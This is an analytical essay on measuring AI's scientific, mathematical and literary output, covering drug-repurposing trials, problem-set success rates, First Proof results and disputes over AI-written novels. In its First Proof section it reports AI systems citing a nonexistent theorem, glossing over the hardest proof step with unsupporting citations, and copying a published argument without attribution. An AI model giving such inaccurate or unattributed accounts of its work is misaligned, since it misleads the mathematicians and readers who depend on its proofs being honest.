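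Gottweis, Weng and colleagues stress that a drug that works in a dish may not work in patients. The system's contribution is also hard to measure because oncologists chose which of its suggestions to test. A fair measure would require knowing the success rate of drugs the same oncologists picked without the system.

Gary Peltz of Stanford University made a similar small comparison for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Peltz gave the co-scientist a single, carefully written prompt and published both the prompt and the response. The system proposed three drug targets, each a group of proteins that regulate genes. Peltz added two targets that had more support in the literature. The team tested drugs against all five on organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from stem cells. Drugs for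 two of the system's three targets reduced scarring, but drugs for Peltz's two did not.

This is better evidence than a single success, but five targets is a small sample. If two of the five were bound to work, a system choosing three at random would include both 30 percent of the time. One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already use against cancer. Peltz searched more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis and found just two studies that had tested it directly. The system had therefore picked out a neglected idea, which may be as useful to a laboratory as a new one.

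### Unutmaz's immunology reports

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at The Jackson Laboratory, has been an enthusiastic user of OpenAI's models. A participant in Demski's thread cited Unutmaz's report that o1-pro, a predecessor of GPT-5 Pro, had produced a new idea for immunotherapy, which treats disease by altering the immune system. Another participant warned that Unutmaz was an early tester for OpenAI and tended to be excited about AI. Wyeth asked whether the model's suggestions had worked, and nobody in the thread could point to an experiment. The report is therefore evidence only that a leading specialist found the idea impressive.

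Unutmaz later gave a more detailed account in Bubeck and colleagues. Several years earlier, the laboratory had briefly exposed human T cells, a type of immune cell, to 2-DG, a molecule that resembles glucose and interferes with how cells use it. Two weeks later, the culture contained many more Th17 cells, an inflammatory type, and the researchers did not know why. Unutmaz gave GPT-5 Pro the unpublished figure and asked for an explanation.

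The model answered that 2-DG probably did more than deprive the cells of energy. 2-DG also disrupts the attachment of sugar chains to proteins on the cell surface. Without those chains, the cells would respond less to IL-2, a signal that normally holds back the development of Th17 cells. Unutmaz wrote that the laboratory had not thought of this explanation, although it made clear sense afterwards. In a second conversation, the model considered the effect of 2-DG on T cells that kill cancer cells.

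| What GPT-5 Pro suggested | Experimental evidence | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Adding mannose, another sugar, should reverse the rise in Th17 cells | The laboratory had already seen this | A public preprint described the experiment, so the model may have known the result |
| 2-DG weakens the signal that activates T cells | Unpublished experiments agreed | It was one of two explanations the model offered for the same data |
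| A short dose of 2-DG should make engineered T cells kill more cancer cells | An unpublished experiment agreed | The model had just seen that 2-DG reduces two proteins that restrain T cells |
| Weaker IL-2 signalling accounts for the extra Th17 cells | None | The laboratory has not run the experiments the model proposed |

The prediction about cancer cells is the most convincing of these, because the model could not have read the result. It was not a very risky prediction, though. The model already had data showing a decline in two proteins known to restrain the immune attack on tumours, so better killing of cancer cells was the natural guess. The IL-2 explanation, which surprised Unutmaz most, is the only one that has not been tested. Unutmaz still judged that the model had done enough to deserve co-authorship of a new study.

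### Systems that read their own results

Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, analyses experimental data as well as proposing hypotheses. Nature published papers on Robin and Google's co-scientist on the same day in May 2026. Robin's task was to find a drug for macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. It looked for a compound that would make certain cells at the back of the eye better at swallowing waste.

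According to Clinical Laboratory International, Robin arrived at ripasudil, which doctors in Japan use for glaucoma. In follow-up tests, cells treated with the drug took up 1.89 times as much as untreated cells, which was better than the result for an earlier candidate. Robin did more than list guesses, because after the first results it suggested another experiment, measuring which genes the drug switched on. The activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps to transport fats and that earlier research had linked to the disease, rose threefold.

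Robin's developers estimate that it cuts the "cognitive labour" of one such cycle from around 900 human hours to less than two. The estimate covers reading, planning and analysis, so it does not mean that the whole project became hundreds of times faster. *The more you automate, the less you see* includes a table of automated research systems that lists Robin as fully covering only one stage, generating hypotheses. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both Nature papers dealt mostly with simple hypotheses, such as that a certain drug will work for a certain disease.

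Molecular biologists often join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria, which then copy them. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes an experiment in which GPT-5 tried to improve the measured yield of this procedure. The model proposed changes to the standard method, scientists carried them out and uploaded the data, and the model proposed further changes. After several rounds, the same amount of starting DNA yielded 79 times as many correct copies. The model's main contribution was adding two proteins, one that untangles loose ends of DNA and another that guides each strand to its match. People supplied only the goal and the laboratory work, which makes this one of the clearer cases of a model improving an experiment. The significance of the 79-fold increase depends on how good the original procedure was.

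In a later project, GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The researchers had it use a protein that glows green because the glow gives a fast and unmistakable signal. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is usually a "hard-hard problem", in which answers are difficult both to find and to verify.

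Automated experiments are older than language models. Horizons reports that in 2008 the laboratory robots Adam and Eve were already testing substances on yeast cells and deciding what to try next. Chemists have since built similar systems around language models. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes Coscientist, which searches the literature, runs code and designs chemical experiments, and is unrelated to Google's similarly named system. The language model mainly widens the range of questions a system can work on. Adam and Eve worked on a narrow set of questions about yeast, whereas Google's system accepts a research goal in ordinary language from almost any field.

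### The missing failures

A model can write a plausible hypothesis in minutes, but a laboratory may need months to test it. Dolan notes that traditional laboratories are too slow and expensive to try every promising lead. Most suggestions therefore go untested, and researchers have little reason to write about the ones that are tested and fail.

Suppose a system is right once in twenty attempts and a hundred laboratories each ask it one question. About five will get a correct and perhaps startling answer. If only those five publish, readers will see the same five reports they would have seen if five laboratories had tried a system that was always right. More success stories would not help readers distinguish the two cases, because more users will produce more successes even if the system never improves.

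Like the story about the chemist, KIRA6 and the improved DNA procedure show that a model can contribute something, but not how often it does. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to record every suggestion before testing any, then test all of them or a random sample.

Asimov Press' *AI for Science* observes that research articles report positive findings and leave out most of the rest, so scientists waste time and money on experiments that have already failed elsewhere. A language model that learns from those articles misses the same failures. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues list the lack of negative results among the limitations of Google's system, which also relies on open-access papers and can miss work behind paywalls. The system may therefore propose a treatment that looks untried because the laboratory that tried it never published the result.

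## Rates of discovery and tests on fixed sets of open problems

Mathematicians, like laboratories, hear about the problems AI solves but rarely about the ones it fails on. Terence Tao complained about this in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". A company that announces ten solved problems may have tried twelve or twelve thousand, so readers can't calculate its success rate.

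Researchers have two ways to find a denominator. They can measure whether a whole field now produces discoveries faster than before. Failed attempts do not affect that comparison, and researchers do not have to decide how much credit AI deserves. They can also choose a set of problems in advance and report the outcome for every one. This gives a success rate, but only for problems like those in the set.

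### Discovery in whole fields

In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 METR note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush studied the rate of discovery across whole fields. They gathered every public record of discoveries they could find in software security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might become visible. They used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warn that mistakes probably remain. METR describes its notes as rough and unpolished updates.

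The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a program.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Marked as AI finds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data over the internet | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
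| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

At that pace cURL would have reached about 75 flaws by the end of the year, eight times the figure for 2025. Fourteen of the 36 flaws in 2026 ranked above the lowest level of severity, compared with two of the nine in 2025. Only three of those 14 carry an AI mark, so either people found most of them without AI or they did not mention using it.

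METR cites a finding by the security company Vulncheck that newly listed vulnerabilities rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while those with known attacks rose only 10 percent. Attackers can take months or years to use a flaw, so known attacks may yet catch up.

In mathematics, METR found a smaller and less certain rise. It counted solutions to problems on well-known lists, such as the 100 that the mathematician Ben Green has circulated since 2018. Mathematicians settled 13 of Green's problems between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Three more results followed in the eight months after Green revised the list in December 2025. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled one problem, and Ma, Tang and Xu settled another. OpenAI's model Astra settled half of a third by constructing a non-sofic group, an infinite system of symmetries that finite shuffles cannot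 approximate. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, an eight-month period would have three or more about one time in eight.

METR considered the Millennium problems too sparse to show any trend, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven by then. The technology writer 刘 (2026) reported in *推荐一个全新的Benchmark* that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with a formal proof in Lean. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Two solutions in under three months, after one in 26 years, are hard to attribute to chance. The Riemann hypothesis is also on David Hilbert's 1900 list of problems, where METR had found no solution credited to AI.

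Papers are easier to count than solved problems, but their number is a weaker measure of discovery. The preprint server arXiv received 377 papers in combinatorics in January 2026 and 743 in July. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), which looked at all fields in June, found that the number of papers had grown dramatically only in AI itself, where it had more than quadrupled in recent years. Elsewhere the rise was slight, recent and confined to a few fields. *AI in math*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a more direct sign of AI's influence. It found that 4 percent of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April and 25 percent in August. Only 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI.

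METR found no clear change in the rate of improvement in any of seven long-running records for algorithms. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale since 2013, and its developers credit a language model with a single change, which made the program 0.6 percent faster. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI contributed five improvements, which account for a fairly small share of the total. The lack of a clear change surprised Cunningham and Rush, because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used a simple model and very little computing to beat the best known result on all five of the optimisation problems they tried. A steady rate could hide some help from AI if the remaining improvements are getting harder to find.

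Money may explain part of the gap between security and algorithms. Anthropic alone has offered up to $100 million of free use of its model Mythos Preview to find and fix vulnerabilities, and a field that suddenly spends that much on searching should find more even with the same tools. Secrecy may explain another part, since AI companies have good reason to publish security flaws in other people's software and to keep faster training methods to themselves. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Fable 5 will help with developing advanced language models. METR adds that models may simply be better at some kinds of discovery than others, and that poor records can hide a real acceleration. METR does not choose between these explanations, and the public data are not sufficient to do so. Most sciences also have no single number that tracks progress. Those that do tend to be fields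 where answers are easy to check, which are also the fields where language models do best.

### What counts as a solved Erdős problem

Paul Erdős's problems form a much longer list than Green's. Thomas Bloom began collecting them on his website in 2023. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Terence Tao started a companion page that records what AI contributed to each solution.

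A problem can be listed as "open" on Bloom's site decades after someone solved it, because Bloom has not heard of the solution. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college before finishing, encountered this with Problem 333. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto posted a proof as the first that a language model had found entirely by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published the answer in 1977. In January the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody found an earlier solution. Tao called it a milestone, but noted that most previous AI solutions had later turned up in the literature and that similar results existed even for this one.

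Most of the early count consists of old solutions. Scientific American reported that after October 2025, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved, mainly by searching the literature. Finding a forgotten proof is useful to mathematicians, and it takes skill when the paper never mentions Erdős, but it shows little about whether a model can prove anything new. For comparison, 111 problems changed status in the twenty months before September 2025, and some of those had also been solved years earlier. Bloom warns that the date of a change on the site does not show when the problem was solved. METR instead used the years of the cited papers and found that the rate of solutions had already risen in 2024, which it could not explain.

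Google DeepMind has twice run AI over a large part of the list of Erdős problems, which gives something closer to a success rate. In January 2026 one of its teams reported on 700 problems marked as open. It had found new solutions to four and existing but forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another team ran an agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean, and reported nine solved at a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom looked more closely at the nine. They belong to seven problems, because the 353 statements include separate parts and variants of the same question. Only four of the seven were unambiguously settled. For one of the others, the agent had solved only a variant.

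Even an exact count would mix famous conjectures with forgotten questions. Bloom says that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar methods, and he had long objected to using the site as a test for this reason. He regards the AI solutions to Problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183 as a turning point. All three problems were well known and had been the subject of many earlier papers.

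Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI then built a test from the hardest part of the list. Bloom picked 68 open conjectures that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, and a separate program checks the proof. The model has no internet access but has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

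A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol settled none, as did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. These scores may be too low, because a model that finds a correct argument can still run out of budget while translating it into Lean, especially if it first has to formalise standard theorems missing from Lean's library.

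Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, often with more money. It eventually settled five of the conjectures:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

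Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 at the age of 18, is probably the oldest on the site that was still open. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 received between two and five completed attempts each, and all 172 of those attempts failed. If each attempt had even a 2 percent chance of success, at least one would very probably have succeeded. Astra could solve two of the problems every time, three sometimes, and the rest hardly ever or not at all at these budgets, so its score of 3 percent is not its chance of solving any given problem.

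The cost per solution depends on which attempts one counts. The main run cost about $20,000 and settled two conjectures, or roughly $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and settled five, or about $44,000 each. Reporting only the cheapest success would have given a figure of $47.

### First Proof

When a model fails on an open problem, nobody can tell how hard the problem was. First Proof avoids this by using questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research without yet publishing the answers. They know roughly how long each answer took them to find.

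The first batch, in February 2026, was informal, and the organisers did not grade the results. Howlett (2026) described them as mixed in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems people had chosen the best of a few attempts, and that its process was less rigorous than a controlled evaluation should be. The number of problems was fixed, but outsiders could not tell how many attempts each answer had taken.

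*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems from fields ranging from computability theory to metric geometry, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself and three scaffolds from university teams, running every system themselves with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, and a correct proof could not fail for bad writing or missing citations.

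Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The best answer came from ProofCouncil, a scaffold from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, on a question about a randomly disturbed heat equation that had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. ProofCouncil used a different method from theirs and proved a slightly stronger intermediate result. No system came close on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth about two weeks, working on it a third of the time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to that problem relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Guth, but the paper contains no such theorem. The time a person needed was therefore a poor guide to what the systems could do, at least for these ten questions.

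The referees found that in the weaker answers, systems tended to write out the routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest one, sometimes with a citation that did not support it. Three systems solved a problem about a Möbius band (a strip joined into a loop with a half-twist) by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them copied even the labels in his argument without citing his paper.

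By October the scores had risen. First Proof (2026) reported that in the third batch, with proofs of up to 12 pages, ProofCouncil answered nine of ten problems correctly and GPT-6 Astra seven, each two more than the corresponding system in the second batch. Each problem was solved by at least one system. Wrong answers now lost marks, so a system scored higher by leaving a question blank than by answering it incorrectly.

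ProofCouncil's nine correct answers cost $1,888, or about $210 each, while Astra's seven cost $36, or about $5 each. ProofCouncil is a scaffold that used Astra as one of its models, and it solved two more problems than Astra alone at about fifty times the cost. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists three other entrants, including one from Anthropic and one built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Every answer from the Kimi system contained major errors, although its run cost about $2,000.

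A score of nine out of ten does not mean that AI can solve nine tenths of research problems, because the questions came from mathematicians who had already stated them precisely and knew that a short proof existed. However, the organisers of the second batch first tried the candidate questions on several leading models and kept ten that none of them had solved, which made the test harder than a random sample of such questions. With only ten new problems per batch, a gain of two shows little by itself, but both systems made the same gain and costs fell, so real improvement is the more likely explanation. Adamczewski and Bloom doubt that problems of this kind can still challenge the best systems.

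### Epoch AI's open problems

Epoch AI's other fixed set, FrontierMath Open Problems, consists of questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the set as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik sorted them into four levels of importance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". The set grew to 50 problems in July 2026.

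Each problem is to find a specific object or algorithm that a computer can check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, which is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Computer checking spares human referees from reading hundreds of pages, but requiring it excludes most of mathematics, including any question that only a general proof can settle. Some of the objects may not exist, and Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution its programs could confirm, so even a perfect system would solve fewer than 50.

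Epoch AI runs each leading model four times on every problem. It publishes no percentage scores, because it retires a problem once anyone solves it. The first AI solution came in March 2026, when Barreto and Price used a model to settle a conjecture. Epoch's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* attributes the conjecture to Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried and failed to prove it.

Even this set has changed since people began solving it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, the group removed Brian's problem in July because in hindsight it was not notable enough. It also removed two others because its checking programs might have missed correct answers, and another in September because any solution might be too large to check. Each decision seems reasonable by itself, but AI's record looks worse when a solved problem is removed as too minor and better when an impossible one is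 removed.

Credit has been just as hard to assign. In August a researcher at Anthropic reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668, crediting three people and Claude, and Epoch provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. A day earlier Epoch had credited humans with solving a problem about the symmetries of polynomial equations, because one author said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. In September Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that AI did not solve alone. It advises anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer to count these as AI solutions, so a solution first credited to humans can later be counted as AI's even if the mathematics has not changed.

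Epoch's set also fixes only the number of problems. Anyone may submit a solution, and OpenAI has bought access to the checking programs, so it can test as many answers as it likes. In June Epoch stopped displaying failed attempts on its website, so the public can see that AI has solved a problem but can no longer see how many tries it took.

One of the 50 problems amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which says that a certain kind of four-dimensional space can be smooth in only one way. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in papers dated 4 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The model did this outside Epoch's own test runs.

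Results like this one are far ahead of what public models achieve in controlled tests. In November, researchers at Moonshot AI, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute published TCSExam, a set of 100 theoretical computer science tasks that a computer can mostly grade. 字母榜's *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气* (2026) reports that the models produced some new constructions, but none solved an open conjecture by itself. A month earlier, OpenAI had released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 groups of related results.

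Different budgets probably account for much of the gap. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), whereas Astra's budget was $300 for each Erdős conjecture. The companies also choose which problems to attack and can use models that outside testers cannot yet run. A low score on a fixed set is therefore a fair estimate of what a public model does on an ordinary budget, but not of the most AI can do.

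## Novels written with AI that reached readers

Novelists have a commercial reason to hide their use of a language model, whereas mathematicians who work with one often publish their prompts. "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine," Elizabeth Ann West told The New York Times, as quoted in The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*. West co-founded Future Fiction Press, which publishes only AI-generated novels and labels them on Amazon. Most of what the public knows about novels written with AI comes from the few authors who have chosen to talk, or from disputes in which an author denies using it.

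### Coral Hart's romance novels

Coral Hart, a South African writer in her forties who uses a pseudonym, has published 371 books since February 2025, or about three every five days. Many of them are romances. She had already worked in publishing for 14 years and written several dozen books without AI. She described her method in an interview with the news agency AFP, which The Straits Times published in October as *370 books in 20 months* (2026).

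Hart first spent three months getting to know the models and building what amounts to a scaffold. For each book, she decides on the concept, style, character details and chapter outlines. She said that just asking a chatbot for a book produces a "flaming dumpster fire of trash", because the model has nothing to work with. She also divides the work between models. She finds ChatGPT good at dialogue but terrible at prose, and Claude good at story structure but bad at writing sexual desire. She calls xAI's Grok "completely unhinged" but finds it useful for sex scenes.

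The first draft is generally not good. Hart runs it through AI for developmental edits, which deal with plot and structure, and then again to fix continuity. In the second pass, the AI checks for dropped plot threads, unfinished character arcs, dull middles and characters whose eye colour changes. A human proofreader then removes any remaining phrases that sound like AI and does some rewriting.

Even when a person has outlined the chapters, the drafts contain the kind of contradictions that researchers have counted in controlled tests. Models also do much of the work of fixing them. The finished book's long-range coherence therefore comes from a human outline, several passes by models and one human reading. Hart has not said how many errors are left for the proofreader.

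When Hart started, she could produce only one paragraph at a time, and each usually took two or three prompts. Now she can draft a whole book in one sequence. She says the models have "improved vastly" in their prose, syntax and sentence structure. Her testimony is useful because few people have tried the same task so often over the same period. But she also had 20 months to improve her own system, and she does not separate the effect of that from the effect of better models. The system also starts with her outline, so it is not writing a book from a single prompt.

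Her sales are harder to establish. In February 2026 she told The New York Times that she had earned a six-figure sum from about 50,000 sales of more than 200 novels, according to Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself*. That averages about 250 copies per novel. She had published the books under 21 pen names, and none was a huge hit, according to Futurism's summary of the same interview. By October she estimated that she had sold more than a million books in digital, print and audio, and said she had earned more than $1 million so far in 2026. One novel had reached Amazon's top 100.

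If both totals cover the same things, Hart's sales grew twentyfold in eight months while her catalogue less than doubled. That is possible after heavy publicity, but the later total may include formats or older books that the earlier one excluded. Both figures come from Hart, who has trained several hundred people in her method and is about to launch software for AI authors. Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable* objected to the February story partly because both authors in it sell courses on writing romance with AI. Even the lower figure would mean that tens of thousands of people paid for novels that models had largely drafted.

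### Attempts to automate the whole book

Hart still plans her books, but the artist and programmer Ross Goodwin gave up much more control in 2017, when he drove from New York to New Orleans with a laptop connected to a camera, a microphone, a GPS receiver and a clock. A neural network he had trained on poetry and fiction turned their readings into text, one letter at a time, which a small printer printed on rolls of receipt paper. A French publisher released the uncorrected text as *1 the Road* in 2018. The book reads as a series of disconnected observations, many of them marked with the time. The order of events came from the trip, and the network had no plot to keep consistent.

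In 2023 the Canadian novelist Stephen Marche produced a more conventional story, a short murder mystery called *Death of an Author*. He worked out the plot, had ChatGPT write passages from detailed instructions, and used a second program to adjust the style and a third to suggest images. He estimated that machines wrote 95 percent of the words. Word count is a poor measure of a machine's share of the work, because someone who writes only a two-page outline for a 300-page novel may still have made most of the decisions that hold it together.

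Today's models are far more capable than the ones that Goodwin and Marche used, so neither book indicates what full automation would now produce.

### *Shy Girl* and the prize story in *Granta*

Hachette, one of the world's largest publishers, cancelled Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 over suspicions of AI use. According to shado mag, this was the first time a mainstream publisher had pulled a commercial novel for that reason. Ballard denied writing the book with AI and told The New York Times that an acquaintance she had hired to edit an earlier, self-published version had used it.

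If Ballard is right, a model revised a story that a person had invented, planned and drafted, but if Hachette's strongest suspicions are right, a model wrote a novel good enough for a major publisher to buy. The cancellation does not show which happened, since a publisher can withdraw a book it no longer trusts without knowing how it was written.

A winning story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which appeared in the literary magazine *Granta*, led to a similar dispute. Entries can be no longer than 5,000 words, so even proof that a model wrote the whole story would be weak evidence about long-range coherence. A writer can check a story of that length for contradictions in less than half an hour.

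### *C'était ça ou mourir*

The dispute over Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die") would matter more as evidence, because the book is a full novel and the literary world had already praised it. It is the first novel by Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer. On 2 September 2026 the Académie Goncourt, which awards France's best-known literary prize, included it in a first selection of 16 novels. It was also under consideration for the Médicis and Femina prizes, and on 21 September it won the Fnac novel prize.

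A few hours later an anonymous account on X, "Balance ton Claude" (roughly, "Report your Claude"), declared that AI had written almost the entire book. The account had put several passages, including the first two chapters, through Pangram, an American program that tries to detect AI-generated text, and reported that Pangram classed nearly all of them as 100 percent AI (Casaux, *IA ou pas ?*, 2026). Other people's tests attributed more than 90 percent of the text to AI, according to Yaktu's *Thélyson Orélien nie avoir utilisé une IA pour écrire son roman* (2026).

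Orélien said he had never used AI to produce texts. His publishers, Grasset in France and Les Éditions du Boréal in Quebec, supported him. Meanwhile, other critics accused him of plagiarism in earlier writings, and he later admitted the plagiarism.

The Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its selection on 25 September, according to *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy* (Murua, 2026). The academy's president, Philippe Claudel, later gave two reasons for the removal, the strong suspicion of AI use and the plagiarism, and said that the evidence pointed the same way whichever detector one used, according to RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026).

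The accusation did not immediately hurt sales. Recounting how the scandal began, Beaufils (2026) put them at 40,000 copies in *Du nom que l'on donne aux "affaires"*. RTL's *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* (2026) reported that nearly 65,000 copies had sold in six weeks by the end of September, with a peak after the accusation. Sales slowed later, though Boréal would not give figures.

In September Boréal announced that Orélien was collecting evidence of how he wrote the book. By 17 October he had given this up, Glorieux (2026) reported in *Allégations d'IA*. Boréal said that it respected his decision but would have preferred to give definitive answers. Four days later it announced that AI had played a part in the writing, and ended its relationship with him. Boréal based this conclusion on traces of AI in the metadata of the novel's working files (information that software stores with a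 document, such as which program created it and when), according to Fabris (2026) in *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman*. Orélien still maintained that he had written the book himself (RTL, *Le livre a été écrit par moi*, 2026).

Unlike a detector's score, which is based on how the prose reads, the metadata is evidence of how someone made the files. Boréal had also backed Orélien for a month and had little to gain from changing its mind. But the traces do not show exactly what the AI did, as Legouge (2026) pointed out in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score*. It might have drafted the chapters from a short instruction, rewritten Orélien's own draft or corrected his grammar. Nobody has publicly established which of these it did, how much of the published text came from a model, or who devised the plot.

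### How a detector reaches its verdict

Pangram is a neural network that classifies text as human or AI writing. It does not search for a passage's source, as a plagiarism checker does. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who founded the company behind it, explained the method in a 2024 technical report. They collected many human texts, had language models write a counterpart to each on the same subject and of similar length, and trained the network to tell the two groups apart. Because each pair matches in subject and length, the network has to rely on other differences, such as word choice and sentence structure. They then ran it on many more human texts, generated counterparts to those it wrongly labelled as AI, and trained it again.

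Pangram labels a text but gives no evidence that a reader could check. Its percentages are also easy to misread. A result of 94 percent means that Pangram attributes that share of the text to AI, not that there is a 94 percent probability that AI wrote it.

A detector can label human writing as AI (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative). Pangram advertises a false-positive rate of 0.0041 percent, or about one human text in 24,000. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an independent comparison by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, found that Pangram made very few errors of either kind, and fewer than the other detectors tested.

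The account "Balance ton Claude" used the advertised false positive rate of 0.0041 percent to claim near certainty. More than twenty passages had tested positive, so it raised the rate to the twentieth power, which gives a number with 87 zeros after the decimal point. Casaux explained that this is wrong because multiplying the probabilities requires the tests to be independent, and all the passages came from the same book. If something in Orélien's style causes a false positive, it can do so twenty times. Agreement between different detectors has a similar weakness, since programs trained on similar material may make the same errors.

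The advertised figure is also the share of human texts that Pangram wrongly flags, not the chance that a flagged text is human. That chance depends on how common AI writing is. Suppose AI wrote ten of the 1,000 novels in a publishing season, and Pangram catches all ten. At the advertised rate, it would almost certainly flag none of the other 990, so a flagged book would very probably be by AI. But if the rate for literary novels in French were 1 percent, it would wrongly flag about ten, and a flagged book would be as likely to be human as not. The case against Orélien based on Pangram alone therefore depends on whether a rate measured on other texts holds for a novel like his. Pangram's good record makes it reasonable to suspect AI, but it can't replace knowledge of how he wrote the book.

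False negatives matter more for books like Hart's, because her proofreader removes the phrasing that reveals AI use. Passing a detector does not prove that a person wrote a text, especially if its author revised it until it passed.

Literary prizes now have to decide how to check entries for AI writing. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, considers several options, including staff who can recognise it, research into authors' habits and certificates from outside companies. One such company, Verify My Writing, uses the AI detector Pangram, so a prize that asked for its certificate and then ran Pangram would largely be repeating the same test.

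### What sales and prizes can show

Hart's sales are more informative in one respect, because she discloses her use of AI only when a sales platform requires it, and most of her readers presumably judged the books as ordinary romances. She was just starting when Wyeth wrote in February 2025 that language models had produced nothing anyone would want to read. If her figures are roughly right, models now write prose that many people will pay for, at least when a professional plans the stories. Her figures don't show whether anyone will want to read a particular one of her books a year later, which was part of Wyeth's test.

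A sale is still weaker evidence than it looks, because people buy a book before they read it. Covers, prices, advertising and subject all affect what they buy, and Hart bases her books on detailed market research. She argues that readers return bad books. If so, the return rate, or the share of readers who buy another title under the same pen name, would be a better measure than total sales. For Orélien's novel, copies sold before 21 September are better evidence of its appeal than those sold afterwards, when some buyers must have been curious about the scandal.

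The Fnac prize is stronger evidence of quality, since its judges read the novel and chose it before the accusation. Its value as evidence about AI depends on how much of what they admired was written by a model, and the metadata is consistent with a model having drafted most of the book or only corrected a human draft. If a model drafted most of it, then AI can produce literary fiction that experienced readers rank among the best of the season, but if it only made corrections, the prize is almost no evidence about the model.

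Hart's catalogue gives a rough count of attempts as well as successes, which is rare in this debate. Of 371 published titles, she has named one that reached Amazon's top 100. That record is relevant to forecasts of an AI-written bestseller, but it reflects her marketing as much as the models' writing and leaves out any books she abandoned before publication. She publishes too quickly for anyone to read many spare drafts of each book, so she probably does not rely on a person to choose the best of dozens. However, a model could do some of the choosing, and she has not published a count of discarded drafts.

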